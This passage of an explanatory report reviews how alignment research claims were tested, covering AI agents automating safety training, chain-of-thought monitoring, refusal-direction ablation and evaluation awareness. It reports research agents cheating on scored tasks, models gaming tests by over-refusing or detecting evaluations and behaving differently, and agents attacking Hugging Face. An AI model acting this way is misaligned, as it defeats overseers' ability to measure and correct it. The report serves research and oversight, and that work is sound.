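| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
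| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

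Each agent read a survey of earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. If the monitor approved the code, the method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The rules banned training on benchmark data or on text from a stronger model. The agents saw one another's scores and kept working for up to 48 hours.

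Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. This resembles PGR, but with perfection as the ceiling instead of a model trained on correct labels. The overall score was the geometric mean, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n).

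If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). If the method closed none of the gap on the third benchmark, the overall score would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by solving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

Many of the agents' methods drew on research they had read. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described, a defensive use of that discovery. The best method for reducing sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from sycophantic answers and then trained the original to imitate the copy.

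### Hidden tests and what they missed

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in different material. For example, the visible tests of power seeking included text adventures, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

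The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, a tool in which a model invents scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour and a model judges the resulting conversation. Scores ranged from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

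They also applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, often from a different developer. The improvement on the hidden benchmark held every time. The largest jump was from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to a 14-billion-parameter Phi, which is still small compared with commercial models.

Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer conversations. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking for two failures. On deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. One of the worst-ranked methods, whose benchmark score was barely positive, raised this to 8.1, while a mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4 and the top-ranked method to 5.7. Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking.

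The capability check was also lenient. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, and rejected a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score lay below the untrained model's. A method usually failed only if its score dropped by more than 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". The full report's abstract describes the methods as preserving general capability, while the summary on the team's blog says "largely preserving".

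In further experiments, agents worked on ten failures at once, a slightly different set from before, in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger. This time the agents were optimising the audit score itself, so it was no longer an independent test.

The same caution applies to the most striking experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the audit with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

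### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the humans, but this includes three failures on which no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

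Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people never saw a result, so they couldn't fix a bad setting or drop an idea that failed, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it's too high on average. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. An error that large couldn't explain the result on jailbreaks, but it would account for more than half of the lead on sycophancy.

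A better-matched experiment tested whether human ideas help the agents. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that for problems like these, people contribute more by choosing and checking the benchmarks than by proposing methods.

Some agents again tried to cheat. A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

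### Optimising a single benchmark

The agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once, which seems to have mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Oddly, it closed 69.4% on a fourth test, which involved using tools. Optimising for one benchmark can therefore produce a method that works on others, but nobody could have predicted which ones.

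They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks it hadn't seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can do well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests too often closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%. Without that check, the best result would have come from a nearly useless model.

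### Problems without a benchmark

These results support the second bet for failures that people can already define, provoke and measure in several ways. For those, agents can search through training methods faster and more cheaply than people can. It is too early for a verdict, because Wen and Kirchner took part in both studies and no separate group has replicated the work, though the researchers have published their code. Anthropic calls the August results "early positive signals" and notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

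Chen and colleagues deliberately left out work that people find hard to supervise. They used a benchmark to judge whether a method worked. When a person has to judge instead, an agent's mistakes can pass unnoticed, so Bowkis and colleagues think automating such work could be dangerous. New or very rare failures have no benchmark for agents to optimise. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test would take far longer than the half-hour experiments in Chen and colleagues' study.

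Their examples of hard-to-supervise work include eliciting latent knowledge and overseeing systems more capable than people. The April study measured performance on a version of the second problem, but computing PGR requires correct labels, which people have only for questions they can already answer. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains could be used to train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks, but the agents haven't found one yet.

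## What decided the cases

The nine cases contain eleven claims, because the bets on written reasoning and on weak supervision each include two. In the table, the deciding result is the one that did most to settle a claim, though replications and concessions sometimes came later.

| Case | Claim tested | Proposed | Deciding result | Verdict | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (RLHF) | Comparisons are enough to teach behaviour that people can recognise | 2017 | 2022 | Confirmed | Whether demonstrations of equal cost would work as well |
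| Adversarial training | Repeated attack and retraining makes failures rare even against a determined adversary | 2022 | 2025 | Narrowed to attacks like those used in training | Whether a far better search for failures would succeed |
| Sparse autoencoders | Their features detect known concepts better than raw activations do | 2023 | 2025 | Refuted | Whether they can find dangers nobody suspected |
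| Refusal direction | One direction controls refusals on safety grounds | 2023 | 2024 | Confirmed for open chat models | Closed models, and how to predict which other behaviours can be steered |
| Written reasoning | It shows what decided the answer | Before 2023 | 2025 | Refuted | How much it leaves out in ordinary use |
| Written reasoning | A monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading it | 2025 | 2026 | Narrowed, mainly to long reasoning | Whether it will work on the next models |
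| Truth probes without labels (CCS) | Consistency under negation picks out truth | 2022 | 2023 | Refuted | Whether any method without labels can do so |
| Process supervision | Systems trained on their steps stay competitive | 2022 | 2025 | Narrowed to choosing answers and supplementing outcome rewards | Whether it is safer |
| Debate | Lying is harder than refuting a lie, even before a much weaker judge | 2018 | None | None | The central claim |
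| Weak supervision | A strong model can learn what its supervisor meant, despite wrong labels | 2023 | 2023 | Narrowed: it usually beats its supervisor but falls short of its own ability | Human supervisors and superhuman tasks |
| Automated research | AI agents can do alignment work that has a score | 2026 | None | None | Independent replication, and work without a score |

The claim about refusal is part of a wider one, that high-level behaviours in general follow simple directions. Experiments have narrowed that wider claim.

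### What made a test decisive

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to beat linear probes, a simple but strong baseline. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, which discusses one of the comparisons, says that promising results for SAEs fooled the researchers at first. The advantage kept disappearing when they looked hard for a good baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win".

A baseline shows whether a method is worth using for a task, but a method can lose to a baseline even if the theory behind it is right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more directly, using artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features, but the result is consistent with SAEs' poor performance on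 practical tasks.

A comparison settles little when researchers disagree about the baseline. Researchers who hoped SAEs would succeed chose linear probes as the baseline themselves. Debate researchers, by contrast, still disagree about whether the single adviser they compare debate with should have to defend wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend. They say they tested only whether debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers in areas where someone can verify them, which is a prerequisite of the safety argument for debate. The result also depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues found that less confident people benefited more from debate, while the effect on weaker models ranged from a significant improvement to a decline.

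Adversarial training could be tested decisively only against an adversary that was free to adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, using an adaptive adversary against each.

Wen and colleagues studied AI research agents that were optimising a score. They report that limiting how often the agents could submit results would have curbed cheating only if the limit were very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

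A causal intervention decided the refusal case. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction stopped refusals and adding it caused them, which no linear probe could have shown. They concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, though "necessary" was a little too strong, given the exception they found in Llama 2.

Joad and colleagues later used SAEs to explain why different refusal directions had such similar effects. They found a shared core of refusal features, plus others that shaped the style of each kind of refusal. So SAEs, which did worse than linear probes at detection, still helped researchers understand a mechanism that another method had found.

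Farquhar and colleagues decided the case of contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method for training a truth probe without labels, by proving that its loss doesn't single out truth. The proof covers every model, whereas baselines and attacks have to be tried again on each new one.

Developers' choices strongly influenced the remaining verdicts on training methods. For example, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in a final stage of training R1, once the model's reasoning was solid. By then the company had given up on process reward models.

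The market is a demanding test of whether a method is worth its cost, but it reveals little about why. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one person who disputes Paul Christiano's view of imitation estimates that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credits most of its success to RLHF. Sales figures can't settle the dispute with Christiano, and they are weak evidence about safety.

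### Who ran the test

The researchers who proposed RLHF and weak supervision also ran the main tests of them, and Redwood ran the first test of its own plan for adversarial training. The teams that tested SAEs were not neutral either. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they had put much of their energy into the method. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

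When researchers test their own proposal, a negative result is more convincing than a positive one, because they usually hoped the proposal would work. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood reported that the failures left after adversarial training were less blatant, but after publication the team found a very blatant one.

Outsiders decided the CCS case. Nasr and colleagues, who found this kind of defence weak, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as universities and smaller organisations. Because competitors published the finding together, it is hard to dismiss as an attack on one company's product.

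Capabilities teams decided two of the cases without setting out to test an alignment claim. DeepSeek wanted a model that reasoned well. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* attributes ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman, who was focused on reinforcement learning, and thinks he would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Such teams have no stake in whether an alignment researcher was right, and they can test a method at full scale. But they stop testing once the product works, which is probably why nobody has compared process and outcome supervision for safety at that scale.

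Often only the developer can run the full test on the newest models' written reasoning. OpenAI reported, against its commercial interest, that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that the disclosure brought OpenAI considerable scrutiny, but that the company released the model anyway.

### Whether open weights helped

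Open weights made some checks faster, as with the refusal direction. They also made the test of CCS fairer, because Farquhar and colleagues could run part of it on T5-11B, a public model that Burns and colleagues had used. A change of model therefore could not explain the failure.

Outsiders can also repeat Wen and colleagues' main experiments, which used open Qwen models, but not the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which used Anthropic's production systems.

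Monitoring of written reasoning is harder still to check from outside. Davies and Bearman looked at what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as watching the model's actions

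None of the three companies has reported on all five, although at least one has reported on each. The disclosures are voluntary and rely mostly on private tests that outsiders can hardly repeat. The companies also use different methods, so their figures are difficult to compare. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat the audit with deeper access.

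Experiments on open models can't fill this gap very well. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, cites earlier work in which monitorability varied sharply between model families. A good result for a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about Claude or Gemini.

Fast progress doesn't always require open weights. Ouyang and colleagues tested RLHF on a closed model, and people only had to read the answers to say which they preferred. Access to the weights matters much more when a claim is about what happens inside the model.

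### Verdicts that can expire

The proof against CCS applies to future models too, because it concerns the loss function and not any particular model. The results of the accompanying experiments depended more on the model. In the experiment where probes learned Alice's opinion of a film review, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

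Verdicts on written reasoning are the most likely to go out of date. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its new Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models. Yet monitoring was still valuable in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. That is a counterfactual claim from the company responsible, and it applies to the models involved in the attack, so it offers little assurance about later ones.

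The refutation of the stronger claim has lasted longer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that chains of thought are not entirely faithful even in models trained to reason at length. A future model's chain of thought might be faithful enough to rely on, but someone would have to show that for that model.

Some verdicts could also improve with newer models. OpenAI says new safety training has made Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long interactions. It used jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and new automated attacks to measure this. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the original claim for adversarial training also requires that determined outsiders fail to jailbreak the model.

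The case against SAEs likewise covers only the designs researchers tested. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, which seemed to reduce feature absorption. This is the fault that makes an "animal" feature fail to activate on dogs. Kantamneni and colleagues also say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the agents that worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, warns that researchers have to choose benchmarks again for different models, because the tasks become too easy as models improve. Even a replicated success on today's small models would therefore need new tests before anyone could claim it for larger ones.

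### Confirmations and refutations

Experiments can confirm a bet as quickly as they can refute one. The key experiment on the refusal direction came only about a year after researchers proposed steering models in this way. The deciding result against CCS also came a year after the proposal, and the results against SAEs came within two years. RLHF, however, took five years to confirm.

RLHF became convincing only once the underlying models were good enough, so its delay also had little to do with how hard success was to recognise. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* recalls that most follow-up methods did not work that well on GPT-3.

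The order even reverses if a claim counts as settled only once another group replicates the result or a proposer accepts a refutation. By that measure, the refusal direction took less than two years to settle, counting from the first steering papers. CCS took more than two, because one of its proposers did not publish their agreement until 2025. Others had accepted the objection sooner. In 2024, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tried to repair the method because the most prominent remaining feature might not be knowledge.

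How cleanly experiments settled a claim seems to depend more on the claim's form than on whether it turned out true. "Only truth is consistent in this way" and "the reasoning shows whatever decided the answer" are general claims, which a few solid counterexamples can refute. The confirmed claims were more modest. Arditi and colleagues needed to show that a direction with certain effects exists, and Christiano's team claimed only that comparisons could teach behaviour people recognise. Clear successes are strong evidence for claims like these.

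The refutation of the claim for SAEs was messier because the claim was about which method does better across many tasks. Refuting such a claim takes many experiments, much as confirming it does, and Smith and colleagues changed their priorities only after failures had accumulated.

Negative results can also mislead, as those from the first debates about long texts did. A refuted method can still be useful, as CCS was to one of Wen and colleagues' agents once a weak model's labels supplied the information that consistency could not.

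When experiments settled a claim, they most often narrowed it rather than confirming or refuting it. Later summaries can report such results accurately. For example, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the evidence for weak-to-strong generalisation as real but not present across all tasks. Later work tends to qualify confirmed claims too. *Minionese* treats the original refusal result as the basis for later work that has complicated it.

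Nine chosen cases can't show how often alignment claims succeed or fail, or that refutations are generally quicker. The table contains three refutations and two confirmations. If the refusal case were judged by the wider claim about steering, it would count as narrowed, and RLHF would be the only confirmation.

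## Whether the verdicts count against the claimed asymmetry

The argument against the verifiability asymmetry is that if progress in alignment were much harder to verify than progress in capabilities, few alignment claims would have met a decisive test. Experiments have settled nine of the eleven claims behind these bets, most within about three years, which on this argument means the asymmetry is overstated.

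The premise about the nine verdicts is fairly safe, even if some of the labels are debatable. The other premise is weaker, because "verify" can mean several things. People who defend the asymmetry may believe any of these claims:

- Nobody can reliably check a single alignment result, such as whether a new training method made a model more honest.
- People can check single results but can't combine them into justified confidence that a system is safe.
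- The final test, in which a system gets real power and people see what it does, is safe enough to run for capabilities but not for alignment.

Only the claim about single results predicts few verdicts. Gao's trillion-dollar comparison, for instance, is about the final test, so he could accept all nine verdicts without changing his mind.

### Checking a single result

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds of research by how easily people can check the results. In "number-go-up" research, people only need to see whether a clear measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Normal science takes more judgement, because people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. It still has a good record, which Carlsmith attributes to constant contact with experiments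 and to mathematics, where people can check arguments quite reliably. People judging conceptual research have neither, so they can only think about it and argue, as in philosophy or futurism, where disagreements tend to persist.

Capabilities research has a lot of number-go-up work, but Carlsmith thinks some capabilities research is normal science, as is much alignment research. The settled bets fit this well. Raters' preferences gave RLHF a number to improve, the refusal experiments were normal science, and a proof decided the CCS bet. Carlsmith classes the original 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual research. Debate has since had many experiments but is still the only claim more than a year old without a verdict.

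Alignment researchers are better off than biologists in one respect, because they can read and change a model's activations and repeat an experiment at computer speed. A neuroscientist could not remove one direction from a person's brain activity, watch a behaviour disappear, and then restore that direction. Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers often need less computing power than capabilities researchers.

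Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is also optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from around the turn of 2026. Earlier in 2025, deception and cheating in new reasoning models had worried him enough to write an internal memo, which he now thinks was too pessimistic. His main evidence is automated audits like those Chen and colleagues ran with Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the models Anthropic released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. After Anthropic added training data aimed at reducing harmful actions by agents, the measured rate of such actions fell to almost zero.

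The audits have become large. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview in 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card.

Leike calls the audits very imperfect, but a score that improves from one model to the next looks a lot like progress in capabilities research. He lists other areas where researchers can measure progress, including weak-to-strong generalisation and AI control, which tries to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so their methods had little to improve.

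The number of verdicts is weak evidence, though, because this report includes only bets that experiments had already tested. Suppose experiments settle 10% of alignment claims if the asymmetry is strong and 50% if it is weak. Finding nine settled claims among eleven chosen at random would then be about 600,000 times as likely if the asymmetry is weak. But someone who searched a hundred claims for settled ones would have about a 68% chance of finding at least nine if the asymmetry is strong, and would almost certainly find nine if it is weak. Finding nine that way would therefore hardly favour either view.

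A selected sample can still refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that nobody can check alignment results. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why so many researchers, including some of the proposers, came to agree about CCS and sparse autoencoders. But the sample can't show how common such agreement is.

The verdicts also concern models whose work people can still understand. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that when people need a model's help to review a transcript today, it is because the transcript is long, not because they couldn't understand it.

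Yet Hubinger's own forecasts show that present models can provide some evidence about later ones. In early 2024 he put the chance that pre-training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model at 5–10%. After nearly two years in which larger models showed no sign of this, he lowered the figure to 1–5%. He had been more worried that extensive training on long real-world tasks would select for models that seek power, and had put the chance of that at 20–25%. Developers had done too little training of that kind to test this forecast.

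The most direct evidence against the asymmetry would have been a verdict that settled a question people couldn't check at the time, and none of the nine did. The proof against CCS comes closest, since it applies to models whose beliefs nobody can check. But it shows what a loss function can't do, which is easier than showing what a model believes.

### Models that recognise a test

A result about a model's behaviour may not hold outside the test if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. Anthropic also said in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.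 In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models all did worse on a test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This is the opposite of the natural expectation that models behave better when they know about a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that this was an evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

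What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling the models only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially.

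The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. But if gaps vary this much, a test can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a model that respects warnings 80% of the time in real use but does 37 points worse in tests would score 43%. One with a 75% rate in real use and a 10-point gap would score 65% and look much safer.

There is also some evidence that models behave better in tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

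Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on peralice's wider benchmark, where it cheated about 10% of the time, against 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. The work took a few days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that the model's scores improved more than its behaviour.

Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that was causing much of Opus 4.5's evaluation awareness. After the company removed it, the model recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less. He concludes that awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models. That conclusion depends on measuring awareness, which is hard. Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was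 wrong.

Karnofsky warned that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may only have hidden the problem. Carlsmith accepts this danger but thinks it depends on how developers use the test. Training a model against a detector puts much more pressure on the model to evade it than using the detector to check a finished model.

Evaluation awareness therefore makes single results less reliable, but not impossible to check. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because respecting a warning is common and visible in real use. A rare or well-hidden behaviour would not allow that comparison. OpenAI also expects the tests to become outdated, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

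### Adding the results up

Even if every result is sound, someone has to decide what the results imply together. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgment an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the model isn't scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed.

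A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before any studies, that the model is scheming. Each of ten studies would give a favourable result 90% of the time for a safe model and 30% of the time for a scheming one. If all ten results are favourable and the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

Now say that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it's wrong. If it is, the studies give a favourable result 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of ten favourable results from a scheming model becomes

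0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035,

compared with 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 from a safe one. The odds are now only about 10 to 1, and ten more studies with the same assumption would barely improve them.

Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents doing the research would make this worse. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share mistakes, and they can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully. Training on human approval also tends to leave in place the errors people don't notice. Some errors may look strange to a human reviewer, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

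A commenter under Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field run by copies of one model would lose this correction. The commenter also doubts that people could check the fuzzy judgements separately from the rest of the work, since even an agent writing ordinary code has to decide what to plot and which patterns to report.

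Human researchers aren't fully independent either. In five of the nine cases (RLHF, sparse autoencoders, refusal, written reasoning and weak supervision), a team that repeated or extended a result shared at least one member with an earlier team. Two papers from overlapping teams often provide less evidence than two from separate teams, though the overlap doesn't make their findings wrong.

The settled bets also don't show whether any particular model is safe. A developer could know that RLHF works, that one direction controls refusals and that long reasoning helps a monitor, and still be unable to calculate the chance that its next model is safe. With no such calculation to settle the matter, experts combine the available evidence very differently. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency,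 lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The two men's figures are for different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable.

The nine verdicts therefore barely weaken this version of the asymmetry. In alignment, people have to combine the effects of different interventions themselves, a problem capabilities researchers seldom face because a model's performance on a real task already reflects everything they did to it.

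People may get better at judging work they can't fully follow. Bowkis and colleagues point to methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as networks that map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose testing this ability by giving non-experts completed research problems that a model hasn't seen, to find out whether AI assistance helps them reach the known answer. Carlsmith proposes a similar test, in which physicists who don't know string theory would use AI to reproduce recent results in it.

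Outside reviewers could also remove one source of shared error. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is close to the access Davies and Bearman had asked for. It makes the conclusions less dependent on OpenAI's staff, but insiders and outsiders may still rely on the same methods.

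### The test nobody can safely run

Charlie Griffin made the argument about the final test in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. He describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but if the drug fails, patients may have died by the time anyone finds out. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may provide little information about its effects on patients.

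Griffin thinks developers can move gradually from safe tests of capabilities to direct ones. They could train a model to make money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally by raising the value of a company. The risks grow at each step, but even a careless company could learn something from the last one. Developers can't test alignment this directly, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the weights. Griffin also distrusts the safer substitutes, since training AI to produce research that looks good to people may improve only the research's appearance.

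Carlsmith agrees that people can't run this experiment, but denies that this makes the other experiments inadequate. Scientists often predict cases that nobody has observed. For example, he can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, based on what he already knows about Bob.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only a direct test could justify confidence. It is less reassuring about a new kind of AI, because most of what people know about Bob comes from long experience of other people. Carlsmith says it is crucial that an AI system might subvert the tests, for example by pretending to be aligned. He hopes people could study even a superintelligent system before it had a real chance to take over.

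Much of this dispute is about how quickly AI will improve. According to Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He expects alignment to be easier because people can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Griffin also suggests that the disagreement may depend on whether progress is continuous and on how much people can learn from present models.

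The nine cases provide a little evidence on continuity, and it is mixed. Most verdicts have held up across several generations of models. But the case for monitoring written reasoning looked quite strong at the end of 2025 and much weaker less than a year later, although the succession of models in between was otherwise fairly ordinary. The prospects for a safeguard can therefore change a lot even when capabilities improve smoothly.

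The consequences of being wrong are also unequal. Carlsmith points out that a developer can try again if an AI researcher's cheating ruins a training run, but may not get a second attempt if the cheating leaves a critical flaw in the argument that a dangerous system is safe.

### How errors in capabilities research came to light

The asymmetry is a comparison, so it matters how well people verify capabilities. Two well-known errors suggest they are not especially quick about it.

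*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimated how developers should divide a computing budget *C* between a model's size *N* and the amount of training text *D*. It found that *N* should grow roughly as C^0.73 and *D* as C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times as much computing should make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5, or tenfold in this example.

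DeepMind tested its estimate by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing as it had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5% on an exam benchmark where Gopher scored 60%.

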